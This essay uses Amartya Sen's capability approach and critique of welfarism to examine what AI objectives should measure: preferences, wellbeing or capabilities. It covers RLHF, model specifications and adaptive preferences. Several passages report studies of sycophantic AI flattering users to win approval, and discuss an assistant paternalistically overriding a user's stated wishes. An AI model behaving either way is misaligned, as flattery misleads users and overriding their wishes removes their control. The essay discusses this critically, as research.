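# The Capability Approach and Sen's Critique of Welfarism as Guides to AI Objectives

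## Two meanings of utility and what an AI objective is

The capability approach is a way of judging how well placed people are by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly, get about, keep up friendships and take part in community life. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began to develop it in the late 1970s, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version. Sen's approach grew out of his disagreement with welfare economics. Economists in that tradition judged states of affairs only by the utilities of the people in them. Sen called this view welfarism, and he thought it left out information that a sound judgement needs.

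Sen was writing about poverty and public policy, but the same dispute arises in AI design, because anyone who builds a system to help people has to decide, openly or by default, what counts as helping. Developers mostly define it by preferences, meaning what people choose, approve of or rate highly. Some researchers would use wellbeing instead. Capabilities are another option, but it is far from obvious whether they avoid the conflict between preference and wellbeing or only raise it again in another form. The word "utility" obscures this conflict because people use it for both.

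### Asha and the three plans

An invented case helps distinguish the two meanings. Asha is 78, and a home-assistance AI must choose among three plans for her. Plan K keeps things as they are. Plan D has the AI do tasks for her, such as cooking and shopping. Plan R has it retrain and equip her, with exercises, kitchen aids and practice at getting around outside. Asha prefers K to D and D to R.

| Plan | Asha's ranking | Satisfaction | Nourishment | Mobility | Company |
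|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (keep) | 1st | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D (do for her) | 2nd | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| R (retrain and equip) | 3rd | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Satisfaction is how satisfied Asha would be with her life under each plan. The last three columns describe how she would actually live. Higher numbers are better, but each column has its own scale, so a 9 for nourishment can't be compared with a 7 for mobility. A real system would have to estimate these numbers and would get some of them wrong, but this example assumes they are correct.

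### Utility as a record of preference

A preference ordering is a ranking of options, like Asha's K over D over R. A utility function assigns each option a number so that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when she prefers x to y. K, D and R could be assigned 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 99 and −5. Both sets represent only the order of the options, so the −5 doesn't show that R is a disaster for her. Utility in this sense is preference utility. It represents how someone ranks options and doesn't measure how well her life goes.

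Plans rarely have certain results, and for uncertain ones decision theorists use expected utility. They multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A ranking alone is too coarse for choices that involve probabilities, because 3, 2, 1 and 100, 99, −5 express the same ranking but can favor different gambles. The usual remedy is to ask which gambles a person would accept. If u(K) is set at 1 and u(R) at 0, and Asha is indifferent between D for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of K and a 30% chance of R, then u(D) is 0.7. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences over gambles obey a few axioms. The numbers show what risks Asha would take to get K as well as how she ranks the options, but they still represent only her preferences. If she settled on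 those odds more because of her family's worries than her own comfort, u(D) would still be 0.7.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "preference" can itself mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a greater liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. Someone in Asha's position might keep choosing K every morning and still agree, when her doctor asks, that R would be wiser.

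### Utility as wellbeing

In the older sense of the word, used by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, utility was a matter of pleasure and pain, and more of it meant a better life. A number in this sense is meant to measure something about the person, so one can ask how much better off D would leave Asha, or whether she would gain more from it than her neighbour would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that economists were already arguing in the 1950s over whether utility measures welfare in a way that can be compared between people or only represents each person's ranking.

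What the number ought to measure depends on what wellbeing is. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, a paper whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, sort the theories into four families:

- Hedonic theories look to pleasure, life satisfaction and the absence of suffering.
- Conative theories look to the fulfilment of desires, including the desires a person wishes she had.
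- Objective-list theories name goods, such as close relationships or autonomy, that benefit people whether or not they want them.
- Perfectionist theories look to virtue and the exercise of human capacities.

Asha's satisfaction score is a hedonic measure of utility. Plan D scores highest, at 8 against 6 for each of the others, but Asha ranks plan K first.

She may prefer K because she is wrong about how D would feel once she got used to it. Or she may predict this correctly but care more about running her own kitchen than about feeling satisfied. In that case, a desire theorist will say that K really is better for her and that the satisfaction score fails to measure this. So the claim that preference and wellbeing differ always depends on a theory of wellbeing, as does the size of the difference.

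### What an AI objective is

An AI objective is whatever training or planning pushes a system towards. In the simplest case it is a reward, a number R(s, a) that designers assign to taking action a in situation s. A reinforcement learning system adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time, R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …. For instance, a designer could give Asha's assistant one point for every proper meal she eats.

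Nobody knows how to write such a formula for good advice or good conversation, so the developers of language models estimate one from human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. They choose the scores so as to make the observed comparisons likely under a rule such as this:

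P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here β measures how reliably people pick the higher-scoring answer. When β is 1, people pick A 50% of the time if the scores are equal and 88% of the time if A scores two points higher. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

The scores exist to explain comparisons, so they are preference utility by construction. It is easy to mistake them for a measure of how much good an answer does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this confusion throughout the field, where "reward" may mean a preference, a goal, an intention or the intrinsic desirability of a state. They add that the comparisons are seldom preferences in the ordinary sense. The people making them are paid to judge questions such as which reply is more truthful or less harmful, and their own wants as users play little part. *What Do People Actually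 Want From AI?* (2026) makes a related criticism of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model. Its annotators considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but the training procedure combined their feedback into a single signal that counted deep moral commitments and superficial tastes alike.

An objective can also be a written standard. In Anthropic's "constitutional" method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using explicit principles, and the developers train it on the revisions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's current standard, describes itself as playing a crucial role in training and as the final authority on how the model should behave. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a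 public account of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. A written standard can mention several kinds of benefit without reducing them to one number, though a person or model still has to weigh them case by case.

The finished system may not pursue the objective its developers chose. It may learn a different internal goal that correlated with the intended one during training, and this risk exists whichever objective they choose.

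### The preference-based approach and its critics

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant way of thinking about all this "preferentist", and they break it down into four assumptions:

1. Human behaviour comes close to maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and AI systems should meet that standard.
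3. Aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. Aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

Most approaches to alignment, they observe, take on at least two of these.

Their central objection is that preferences are neither basic nor very informative. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and a preference ordering leaves the reasons out. Asha may put R last because the exercises hurt or because she thinks it is too late for her to improve, and the ordering is the same either way. An AI that knows only the ordering cannot tell how she would rank a fourth plan with gentler exercises, or whether news of other people's recoveries would matter to her.

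People sometimes have no preference between their options. The paper's example is someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Such a person may rank neither option above the other without regarding them as equal, and assigning each option a single number cannot represent this. Preferences also change, and they adapt to circumstances, as Sen and Nussbaum both stressed. Expected utility theory does not solve these problems, because it covers how an agent should pursue the preferences it has, not which of them deserve pursuing.

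The paper accepts learned reward functions for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are generally willing to trade quality against cost. For an assistant that accompanies someone through life, it proposes a different target, the norms of the assistant's role. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what a person values, does not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and helps the person make an informed decision.

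That seems right, but we still need to specify what being a good assistant involves. Suppose Asha has heard about R once and said no. Whether a good assistant brings it up again in the spring depends on how much her poor mobility matters, which the instruction "be a good assistant" doesn't specify.

A more conservative response is to keep preferences but correct them, by asking what Asha would want if she had full information or had tried each plan for a month. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ordering can't guide this correction. Observed choices mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and to separate them one has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions disqualify a choice. The paper cites Sen among the writers who have found revealed preference, which economists infer from people's choices, a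 poor measure of benefit. It also argues that values written as loose text lack the structure needed to reason about them reliably.

Despite these criticisms, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes preference-based training as the dominant technical paradigm. The critics also disagree about how much of the preference-based approach to give up. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) rejects observed preferences as a target but keeps the axioms of rational preference as the standard an AI should meet, which is close to the opposite of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further than either and opposes alignment to aggregated human preferences altogether, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction.

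### Choosing between approval and benefit

What people choose or approve of can differ from what is good for them, so designers must specify which of the two an AI objective tracks. Laukkonen and colleagues list this preference-versus-wellbeing problem among the built-in limits of current methods. They note that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding the subject.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree, offers some evidence of this gap. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, although such answers could impair their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked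 the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

By contrast, participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) if anything liked a chatbot less after the researchers made it more sycophantic. The paper concludes that existing models do not flatter users enough to make their choices diverge. The effects on liking were small and consistent with companies having already tuned their models to the amount of flattery users enjoy. If so, companies are already using approval to shape the product, and whether that amount of flattery is also good for users is a separate question.

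*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a deeper worry about approval as a target, which is that satisfied preferences look the same whether a system respected someone's agency or shaped what she came to want. An assistant scored on Asha's approval would get the highest score if it persuaded her to like whatever was easiest to provide.

Switching the target to wellbeing can lead an AI to override what people say they want. An AI that maximised Asha's satisfaction would carry out D despite her stated preference for K, based on its own forecast of her feelings. Laukkonen and colleagues, who favour aiming at flourishing, warn that this can become paternalism unless people keep control over what the system promotes on their behalf.

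The companies' written standards try to accommodate both sides. Askell and colleagues tell the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals and unstated standards, as well as her autonomy and long-term wellbeing. They accept reliance on the AI if the user would endorse it on reflection. For plan D, that means asking whether Asha, after thinking it over, would be glad to have someone else do her cooking. The Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against both optimising for immediate approval and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise what Asha has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has made. These instructions are sensible, but they don't specify which overlooked facts about her life are worth raising.

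### A third kind of information

Applied here, Sen's suggestion is to look at Asha's life as well as her ranking and her feelings. A functioning is something a person does or is, and the table lists three: being nourished, moving about and having company. Her capability set contains every combination of functionings she could achieve, including those she passes up. An evaluator can find out whether Asha is able to reach the shops without asking how content she is, so the information is harder to distort through flattery or low expectations. OpenAI's standard already includes a related idea. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

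If we list each plan's nourishment, mobility and company in that order, K is (6, 3, 3), D is (9, 3, 3) and R is (7, 7, 6). D provides more nourishment than K and the same mobility and company, while R provides more of all three. As long as more of each functioning counts as better, K ranks below R and no higher than D, whatever importance we attach to each functioning. An AI that acted on the functionings alone would therefore reject K, the plan Asha wants most, and so overrule her, as would an AI that maximised her satisfaction.

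The scores in the table don't determine whether D or R is better. D offers better nourishment (9 against 7), while R offers far more mobility and company. To choose, someone has to judge how much a better diet is worth compared with getting out of the house and seeing people.

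## Welfarism and the information it leaves out

Asha would be equally satisfied under plans K and R, so a welfarist who measured utility by satisfaction would have to call the plans equally good, even though R gives her far more mobility. Sen thought such verdicts were mistaken and explained why in a series of papers in the late 1970s. He rejected only part of utilitarianism.

### The three parts of utilitarianism

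In *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Sen and the English philosopher Bernard Williams divide utilitarianism into three claims. Consequentialism is the claim that we should choose actions by the states of affairs they lead to. Welfarism is the claim that we should judge those states by people's utilities alone. Sum-ranking is the claim that we should combine those utilities by adding them up. For example, someone who judges a society by the utility of its worst-off member is a welfarist but rejects sum-ranking. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), Sen criticised utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism.

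Welfarism, sum-ranking and consequentialism each discard information. An official might know everything about n people under some policy, including their health, their friendships, their rights and what they have done to one another. Welfarism reduces all this to n numbers, one utility for each person. Sum-ranking adds these into a single total, so utilities of 9 and 1 count the same as 5 and 5. Consequentialism then judges actions and rules by that total, so who did what to whom matters only if it changes the total. Sen and Williams complain that this treats people as mere "locations of their respective utilities", who count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

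Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, had already described moral principles in this way, by the types of information they make "inadmissible". To find out whether a principle excludes some fact, we can change the fact, hold the admissible information constant and see whether the judgement is allowed to change. Welfarism then amounts to a constraint:

If Uᵢ(x) = Uᵢ(y) for every person i, then x and y are equally good.

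If the choice of plan affects only Asha and utility is satisfaction, the constraint makes K and R equally good. A welfarist may still value mobility as a means to satisfaction, but R gives Asha no more satisfaction than K, so on this view her extra mobility does not make R better.

Preference utility gives a different result, because Asha prefers K to R. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990) calls a view based on preferences "preference welfarism" and one based on happiness "welfare welfarism". He favours happiness, partly because using preferences can count some people twice. If Asha prefers K partly to spare her daughter worry, and the evaluation already includes the daughter's happiness, then using Asha's preference counts that happiness again. So a welfarist still has to solve the preference-versus-wellbeing problem, because welfarism requires only that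 nothing counts directly except the measure we choose.

Some AI objectives have this form. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives alignment methods that maximise the sum of people's utilities within limits, such as a cap on the harm to any individual or group. It illustrates them with real human preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features, so a feature like mobility can raise the total only as far as somebody's preferences give it weight.

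### Dividing 100 units between two people

In his best-known argument against welfarism, from the Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines a disabled person, A, who gets half as much utility from any given income as another person, B. Sen gives no formula, but as an illustration, let A's utility be √x and B's be 2√x, where x is each person's share of 100 units of income.

To maximise the sum of utilities, we transfer income between A and B until one more unit would add the same utility for either person. That happens when 1/(2√a) = 1/√b, where a and b are their incomes, so b is four times a. A gets 20 and B gets 80. A was already worse off than B at any given income and now has less income too.

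The leximin rule does the reverse. It ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person, breaking ties by the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Here it equalises utilities, which requires √a = 2√b, so A gets 80 and B gets 20.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed judging people's advantage by their "primary goods" rather than by utility. These are things he presumed every rational person wants, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Income is the only primary good at stake in this example, so an equal division is 50–50 and gives A nothing extra for the disability.

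So far leximin seems to treat A well. But Sen supposes that A is cheerful, or expects little of life, or believes that the next world will make up for this one. In this example, that outlook adds 7.07 to A's utility at every level of income.

| Rule | Split (A–B) | Utilities (A, B) | Split if A is cheerful | Utilities if A is cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 20–80 | 4.47, 17.89 | 20–80 | 11.54, 17.89 |
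| Leximin | 80–20 | 8.94, 8.94 | 50–50 | 14.14, 14.14 |
| Equal primary goods | 50–50 | 7.07, 14.14 | 50–50 | 14.14, 14.14 |

The cheerfulness doesn't affect the allocation under the largest-sum rule, because a fixed bonus doesn't change how much utility an extra unit of income would add. Leximin now gives A no more than B. Yet A has as much trouble getting about as before. If A still has a claim to extra help, that claim can't rest on a large gain in utility, on low total utility or on a lack of primary goods. Sen concluded that the missing information concerns what he called "basic capabilities", in this case the ability to move about.

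A's contentment may be an adaptive preference produced by the disability, but the argument holds equally well if A was born cheerful.

The example depends on our agreeing that cheerful A has a claim to more, and a welfarist can deny this. Moving 10 units from B to A would raise A's utility to about 14.8 and lower B's to about 12.6, leaving B with less utility than A. Sen presents the example as a test of principles against intuitions about cases, and people who don't share the intuition that A should get more won't find it persuasive.

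Sen's disability case against utilitarianism doesn't assume that disabled people in general gain less from income, and where they gain more, utilitarians will give them more. Sen also rejects the reply that utilitarians could rescale the utilities so that a unit for A counts as larger whenever we think A's need is more important. Maximising the sum would then always favour whoever we thought it should, but the numbers would no longer describe anything about A, and the theory would have no content of its own.

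Leximin has other problems, since it ignores how much people gain or lose and how many of them there are. It ranks utilities of (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1), and it would put the worst-off person ahead of a billion others. Ng gives the example of a mother who can take her neediest child to a mountain resort or stay at home with all five children. The children's welfare would be (10, 10, 10, 10, 9) if she went and (900, 900, 900, 900, 8) if she stayed, so under leximin she should go. Mixing leximin with utilitarianism would make such results less extreme, but it would not help cheerful A, because the mixture would still use only utilities.

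### Primary goods and the charge of fetishism

Rawls's proposal avoids some of these problems. Leximin in utilities gives more income to people who need champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and beer. Rawls's scheme gives people nothing extra for expensive tastes, because he holds them responsible for their own ends.

Sen objects that Rawls treats goods as advantage itself, when advantage is a relation between goods and a person. He calls this an element of "fetishism". The same income does less for someone who has to pay for a wheelchair and taxis. Rawls warned that such hard cases can distract us by arousing pity for people remote from our own lives. Sen answered that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. The problem also extends well beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with health, climate, location,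 working conditions and body size.

Utility concerns what goods do for people, but it measures their mental reaction, which is why A's cheerfulness could hide the disability. Sen wanted a measure that, like utility, focused on the person rather than the goods, but did not depend on how the person felt. He admitted that combining different capabilities into an index would be hard, and added that his criticism of the other measures would hold even if nobody accepted his alternative.

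### Where pleasures come from

Rawls also objected that utilitarians count satisfactions regardless of their source. If people enjoy discriminating against others, utilitarians add that enjoyment to the total. Rawls thought such pleasures were wrong in themselves and should not count.

Sen points out that a much weaker claim is enough to reject welfarism. If we grant that a bigot's pleasure has some value, but less than an equally intense pleasure in food or work, we have used information about the pleasure's source, which welfarism rules out. A critic doesn't have to say that happiness is irrelevant, either. Welfarism excludes all non-utility information, so giving any direct weight to whether someone is hungry, cold or oppressed is inconsistent with it.

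Sen and Williams make a related distinction between two roles utility might have. It could be an admission condition, so that nothing has value unless somebody wants or enjoys it, or it could be the measure, so that a thing's value is proportional to how much people want or enjoy it. One can accept the condition without the measure, but they admit that this leads to an odd jump, since something might be very valuable while one person wants it slightly, and worthless once that person stops caring. They also raise the more radical possibility that a thing can be valuable though nobody wants it, as freedom might be to people under severe oppression who don't have the courage to desire it.

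Some moral claims don't seem to be about wellbeing. A woman who demands the same pay as the men doing her job may care about her standard of living, but her argument is that she does the same work. Sen doubts that such a claim is only an indirect way of promoting wellbeing.

His most direct attack is a case from *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements* (1979), in which two changes produce exactly the same utilities. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, set out the numbers:

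| | x: no change | y: food redistribution | z: torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

In state x, person 1 is poor and hungry and person 2 is rich. In state y, some of person 2's food goes to person 1. In state z, no food changes hands, but person 1, who is a sadist, tortures person 2. Redistribution raises total utility from 140 to 150 and the lowest individual utility from 40 to 70, so utilitarians and supporters of leximin both prefer y to x. Each person's utility is the same in z as in y, so they must judge the two states equally good. Sen would let the difference between taking food and inflicting torture count in its own right, which means rejecting the rule that states with the same utilities are equally good.

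### The welfarism theorem

That rule, called Pareto indifference, doesn't seem very demanding by itself, since it applies only to exact ties. If R gave Asha a satisfaction of 6.1 instead of 6, the rule wouldn't apply to K and R. So one might hope to accept it, treat ties as rare, and use non-utility information in all other cases.

The welfarism theorem rules this out for any method of evaluation that meets two further conditions. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits the result to Sen's 1977 paper and to d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. A later version by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, is the most useful here because it allows the non-utility facts to vary as well as the utilities. The method takes in a description of the options and returns a complete ranking of them.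 Besides Pareto indifference, it must satisfy:

- Unrestricted domain: it gives a ranking for every logically possible combination of utilities and other facts.
- Independence: its ranking of two options depends only on the utilities and other facts of those two.

Independence explicitly lets the other facts in. Even so, the three conditions together exclude them. Applied to Sen's example, the proof goes like this:

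1. Start with two options. "Reform" gives utilities of (70, 80) by redistributing food, and "status quo" gives (40, 100). Suppose the method ranks reform higher.
2. Add a third option that gives (70, 80) by torture. By independence, reform still beats the status quo. By Pareto indifference, the torture option ties with reform, so it also beats the status quo.
3. Keep the torture option and the status quo as they are, but change reform so that it too gives (70, 80) by torture. By independence, the torture option still beats the status quo. Reform ties with it, so reform by torture beats the status quo.
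4. Take away the third option. By independence, reform by torture still beats the status quo.

Unrestricted domain ensures that the method ranks the options at every step. The conclusion is stronger than the verdict on Sen's original table. By the end, redistribution is no longer an option, so nothing ties with torture, but the method must still treat torture exactly as it treated redistribution. Similar steps can change the facts about the status quo. The result is a single ranking of lists of utilities that settles every comparison.

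To count Asha's mobility directly, an evaluator must give up at least one of the conditions. One could reject unrestricted domain because some combinations are impossible, since a severe disability may limit how well a life can go, but Blackorby and colleagues reply that unlikely cases are still useful for testing a method. They keep independence because they think a method that violates it would be inconsistent from one situation to another. They defend Pareto indifference, which Sen rejects, with the more basic idea that if one state is better than another, it must be better for someone. Otherwise we may recommend changes that help nobody and perhaps harm people.

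The step from this idea to Pareto indifference requires a complete ranking. If everyone is equally well off in x and y, neither can be better. Under a complete ranking they must then be equally good, but a partial ranking could leave them unranked.

The economist Kevin Roberts proved a weaker version of the theorem, which replaces Pareto indifference with the requirement that a state is better if everyone has higher utility in it. Non-utility facts can then only break ties. We could prefer redistribution to torture if both gave utilities of (70, 80), but if torture gave (71, 81) instead, we would have to prefer torture. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell later proved a general theorem about this sort of conflict.

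*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) applies the weaker version to an AI that makes policy. It concludes that non-welfare information, including the AI's own judgement, can only break ties and so cannot harm society. How reassuring this is depends on what the utilities measure. Suppose they are satisfaction scores and the AI serves Asha alone. If R and K both score 6, the AI could choose R for the sake of her mobility. If K rose to 6.1, the AI would have to choose K, even if R would let her walk to the shops and K would leave her housebound.

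For those who accept welfarism, the main remaining choice is how to compare utilities between people. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that utilitarianism and leximin differ only in this choice and share all their other axioms. Utilitarianism compares only gains in utility and leximin compares only levels, which is why utilitarianism gave A 20 units and leximin gave A 80. If no comparison between people is allowed, the same conditions lead to Kenneth Arrow's result that one person's preferences must decide everything. A record of only how each user ranks the options contains no such comparison, so an AI developer who wants to aggregate rankings has to get one from another source or relax another condition.

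### Replies on behalf of welfarism

In *Welfarism*, Ng (1981) responds to Sen by accepting that torture should be forbidden and liberty protected, but he regards these as secondary rules, which we keep because breaking them would damage people's attitudes and social harmony and so reduce welfare in the long run. Blackorby and colleagues argue similarly that accepting Sen's table means believing two implausible things, that torturing someone can make up for a lack of food and that losing some food is as bad as being tortured. Victims often suffer for years, and a law that allowed torture would encourage much other cruelty. Our horror at option z may come from knowing all this, even though we are supposed to set it aside in the example.

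This plausibly explains why the case seems so shocking, but if the numbers really did include every effect, welfarists would still have to call torture and redistribution equally good. Ng can't object that the case is unrealistic, since he says that ultimate moral principles must hold in all conceivable circumstances. He relies on the same standard when he imagines the Devil offering each person ten more years of life in return for becoming sterile. Everyone might freely accept, and humanity would die out within about a century. Ng concludes that anyone who would suspend freedom of contract to prevent this can't regard that freedom as a basic right independent of welfare. A critic could equally say that liberty and welfare both matter and that welfare matters more here. Ng rejects such mixed views, but the example doesn't refute them.

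Ng's positive argument starts from the claim that nothing would matter morally in a world without beings that can be happy or miserable. He infers that in our world things matter only through their effects on feelings, because anything that mattered in some other way would also matter in the world without feelings. This doesn't follow, because equal pay might matter only in a world of beings who can feel, and still matter there for reasons other than how it makes them feel. Ng's premise supports the capacity to feel as an admission condition, but not feelings as the measure of what matters.

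Blackorby and colleagues answer the problem of cheerful A differently. They agree that satisfaction and actual preferences are poor measures of wellbeing, and they want an account that covers health, working limbs and senses, autonomy, liberty and good relationships, corrected for lack of information. On such an account A may well be worse off than B despite being cheerful, in which case leximin would again favour A. They add that even Sen's capabilities could fit inside welfarism if we could rank all the combinations of functionings and capabilities by how good they are for a person. They also concede that their axioms lose much of their appeal without a comprehensive account of wellbeing, which matters for AI because user ratings and satisfaction scores are far from comprehensive.

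The philosopher L. W. Sumner, who wrote *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), separates two claims that "welfarism" can cover: that only wellbeing counts, and that wellbeing is subjective. As Blackorby and colleagues explain his usage, wellbeing is subjective if it depends at least partly on the person's own actual or hypothetical attitudes. Sen's example of cheerful A is a problem for people who equate wellbeing with how someone feels, and they can deal with it by adopting a better theory of wellbeing. No theory of wellbeing resolves his torture case, because Sen stipulates that the numbers measure wellbeing correctly. That case and the demand for equal pay both challenge the claim that only wellbeing counts.

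An AI designer could therefore agree with Sen about Asha and remain a welfarist. If wellbeing includes being able to get around, plan R may be better for her than plan K even though she would be no more satisfied, and the two plans no longer tie. The designer would still need a reason to think that mobility is good for Asha when she ranks R last.

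## Preferences shaped by deprivation and by AI systems

Asha may rank R last because she has got used to not going out. A preference or level of contentment that has adjusted to poor circumstances is called an adaptive preference, and Sen and Nussbaum both thought such preferences were a bad guide to how well someone's life goes. But Asha could have come to her ranking in other ways, some of which would make it a much better guide.

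### How a preference becomes adaptive

The philosopher Jon Elster gave an influential analysis in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. On Elster's account, wanting something out of reach is frustrating, and the frustration fades if the person stops wanting it, which happens without her noticing. He distinguishes this from learning, where someone has tried the alternatives and knows what she likes, and from deliberate self-change, as when a Stoic sets out to want less.

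Resignation is different again. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, sees nothing puzzling in a person who still values something but has learnt to be happy without it. Suppose Asha ranks R last and shows little interest in going out. Any of these histories could lie behind that:

| History | What happened | Would she like to walk to the shops? | If walking became easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | She went out daily for years and found she prefers home | No | She stays in |
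| Deliberate change | She decided to value a quiet life and worked at it | No | She mostly stays in |
| Resignation | She thinks she is too old to improve | Yes | She goes out |
| Adaptation | Going out became hard and her interest faded | No | Her interest returns |

A satisfaction score could be the same in all four cases. Asking Asha what she would like identifies resignation, but she would give the same answer under learning and adaptation. The difference between those two appears only when the option becomes available again.

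Sen draws these distinctions less strictly than Elster. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) says that deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that things could change, resigned to fate, or convinced that the existing order is legitimate. Which of these applies matters less for his purposes, because any of them can keep deprivation from showing up in a measure of happiness or desire.

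### Why adaptation would bias the measure

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who can't change poor circumstances tend to become content with them or to want less.
2. Their deprivation doesn't shrink when this happens.
3. So contentment and desire understate deprivation, most of all for the people who have adjusted most.

People can adapt their preferences to deprivation without being irrational. Sen thinks it makes sense to take pleasure in small mercies and to limit one's desires to what seems feasible, since this prevents much disappointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) likewise describes lowering expectations as a way of coping.

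In a simple model, a person's dissatisfaction equals the gap between what she expects and what she has, and her expectations close a fraction λ of that gap every year. After t years the gap is (1 − λ)ᵗ times its original size. If Asha's mobility drops from 7 to 3, the gap starts at 4. With λ at one half, her dissatisfaction falls to 2 after one year, 1 after two and 0.5 after three, while her mobility is still 3. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix this, because averaging reduces random errors but adaptation pushes everyone's rating in the same direction.

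Contentment can also change while a person's preferences stay the same. Sen describes someone who ranks two bundles of goods the same way in two periods but enjoys everything less in the second. Suppose bundle A gives her 6 units of enjoyment and bundle B gives her 7 in the first period, but they give her only 3 and 4 in the second. If she moves from A to B between the periods, her ranking implies that she is better off, although her enjoyment has fallen from 6 to 4. Someone's contentment can also recover while her life gets worse. Her satisfaction scores would then be misleading, but her ranking of the options might still be sound.

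### The Singur survey and later studies

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). According to figures Nussbaum took from Sen, as quoted in Pomona College course notes, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Yet widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition.

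The gap is very large, but the quoted argument relies on the general position of widows, not on medical examinations of the women who answered. It also compares different people at one time, so it can't show that the widows had once felt worse. They may have grown used to illness, learned as girls not to complain, or preferred not to tell an official. Any of these would make self-rated health a poor way to find women who needed a doctor, but only growing used to illness is adaptation.

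Sen later made a similar comparison between Indian states in *Health: perception versus observation* (2002). People in Kerala lived longest and reported the most illness, while people in Bihar had much shorter lives and reported less. Unlike the Singur figures, this comparison includes an independent check on what people reported, which is life expectancy. Still, people who live longer develop more chronic disease, and better medical care detects more of it, so low expectations in Bihar may not explain the whole difference in reported illness.

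Studies that follow the same people over time can test adaptation more directly. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi, 2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovery while the poverty lasted. *Does happiness adapt?* (Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, 2008) followed British people who became disabled and estimated that they regained roughly 30% to 50% of their lost wellbeing, depending on how severe the disability was.

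Premise 1 is therefore false in some circumstances and only partly true in others. The German result gives some support to using satisfaction scores to detect poverty. But these studies test whether satisfaction falls and then recovers, and someone born into poverty may never have had such a fall. Sen and Nussbaum worried most about lifelong deprivation, whose effect on satisfaction is much harder to test.

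### When contented people may be right

A student in the Pomona class suggested that the widows might have had other priorities. Sen's answer is to separate a person's wellbeing from her agency, meaning her success in pursuing whatever goals she has. He notes that some rural Indian women, if asked about their own welfare, might answer by describing their family's. A woman may have the goal of putting her family first, but undernourishment harms her whether or not she mentions it.

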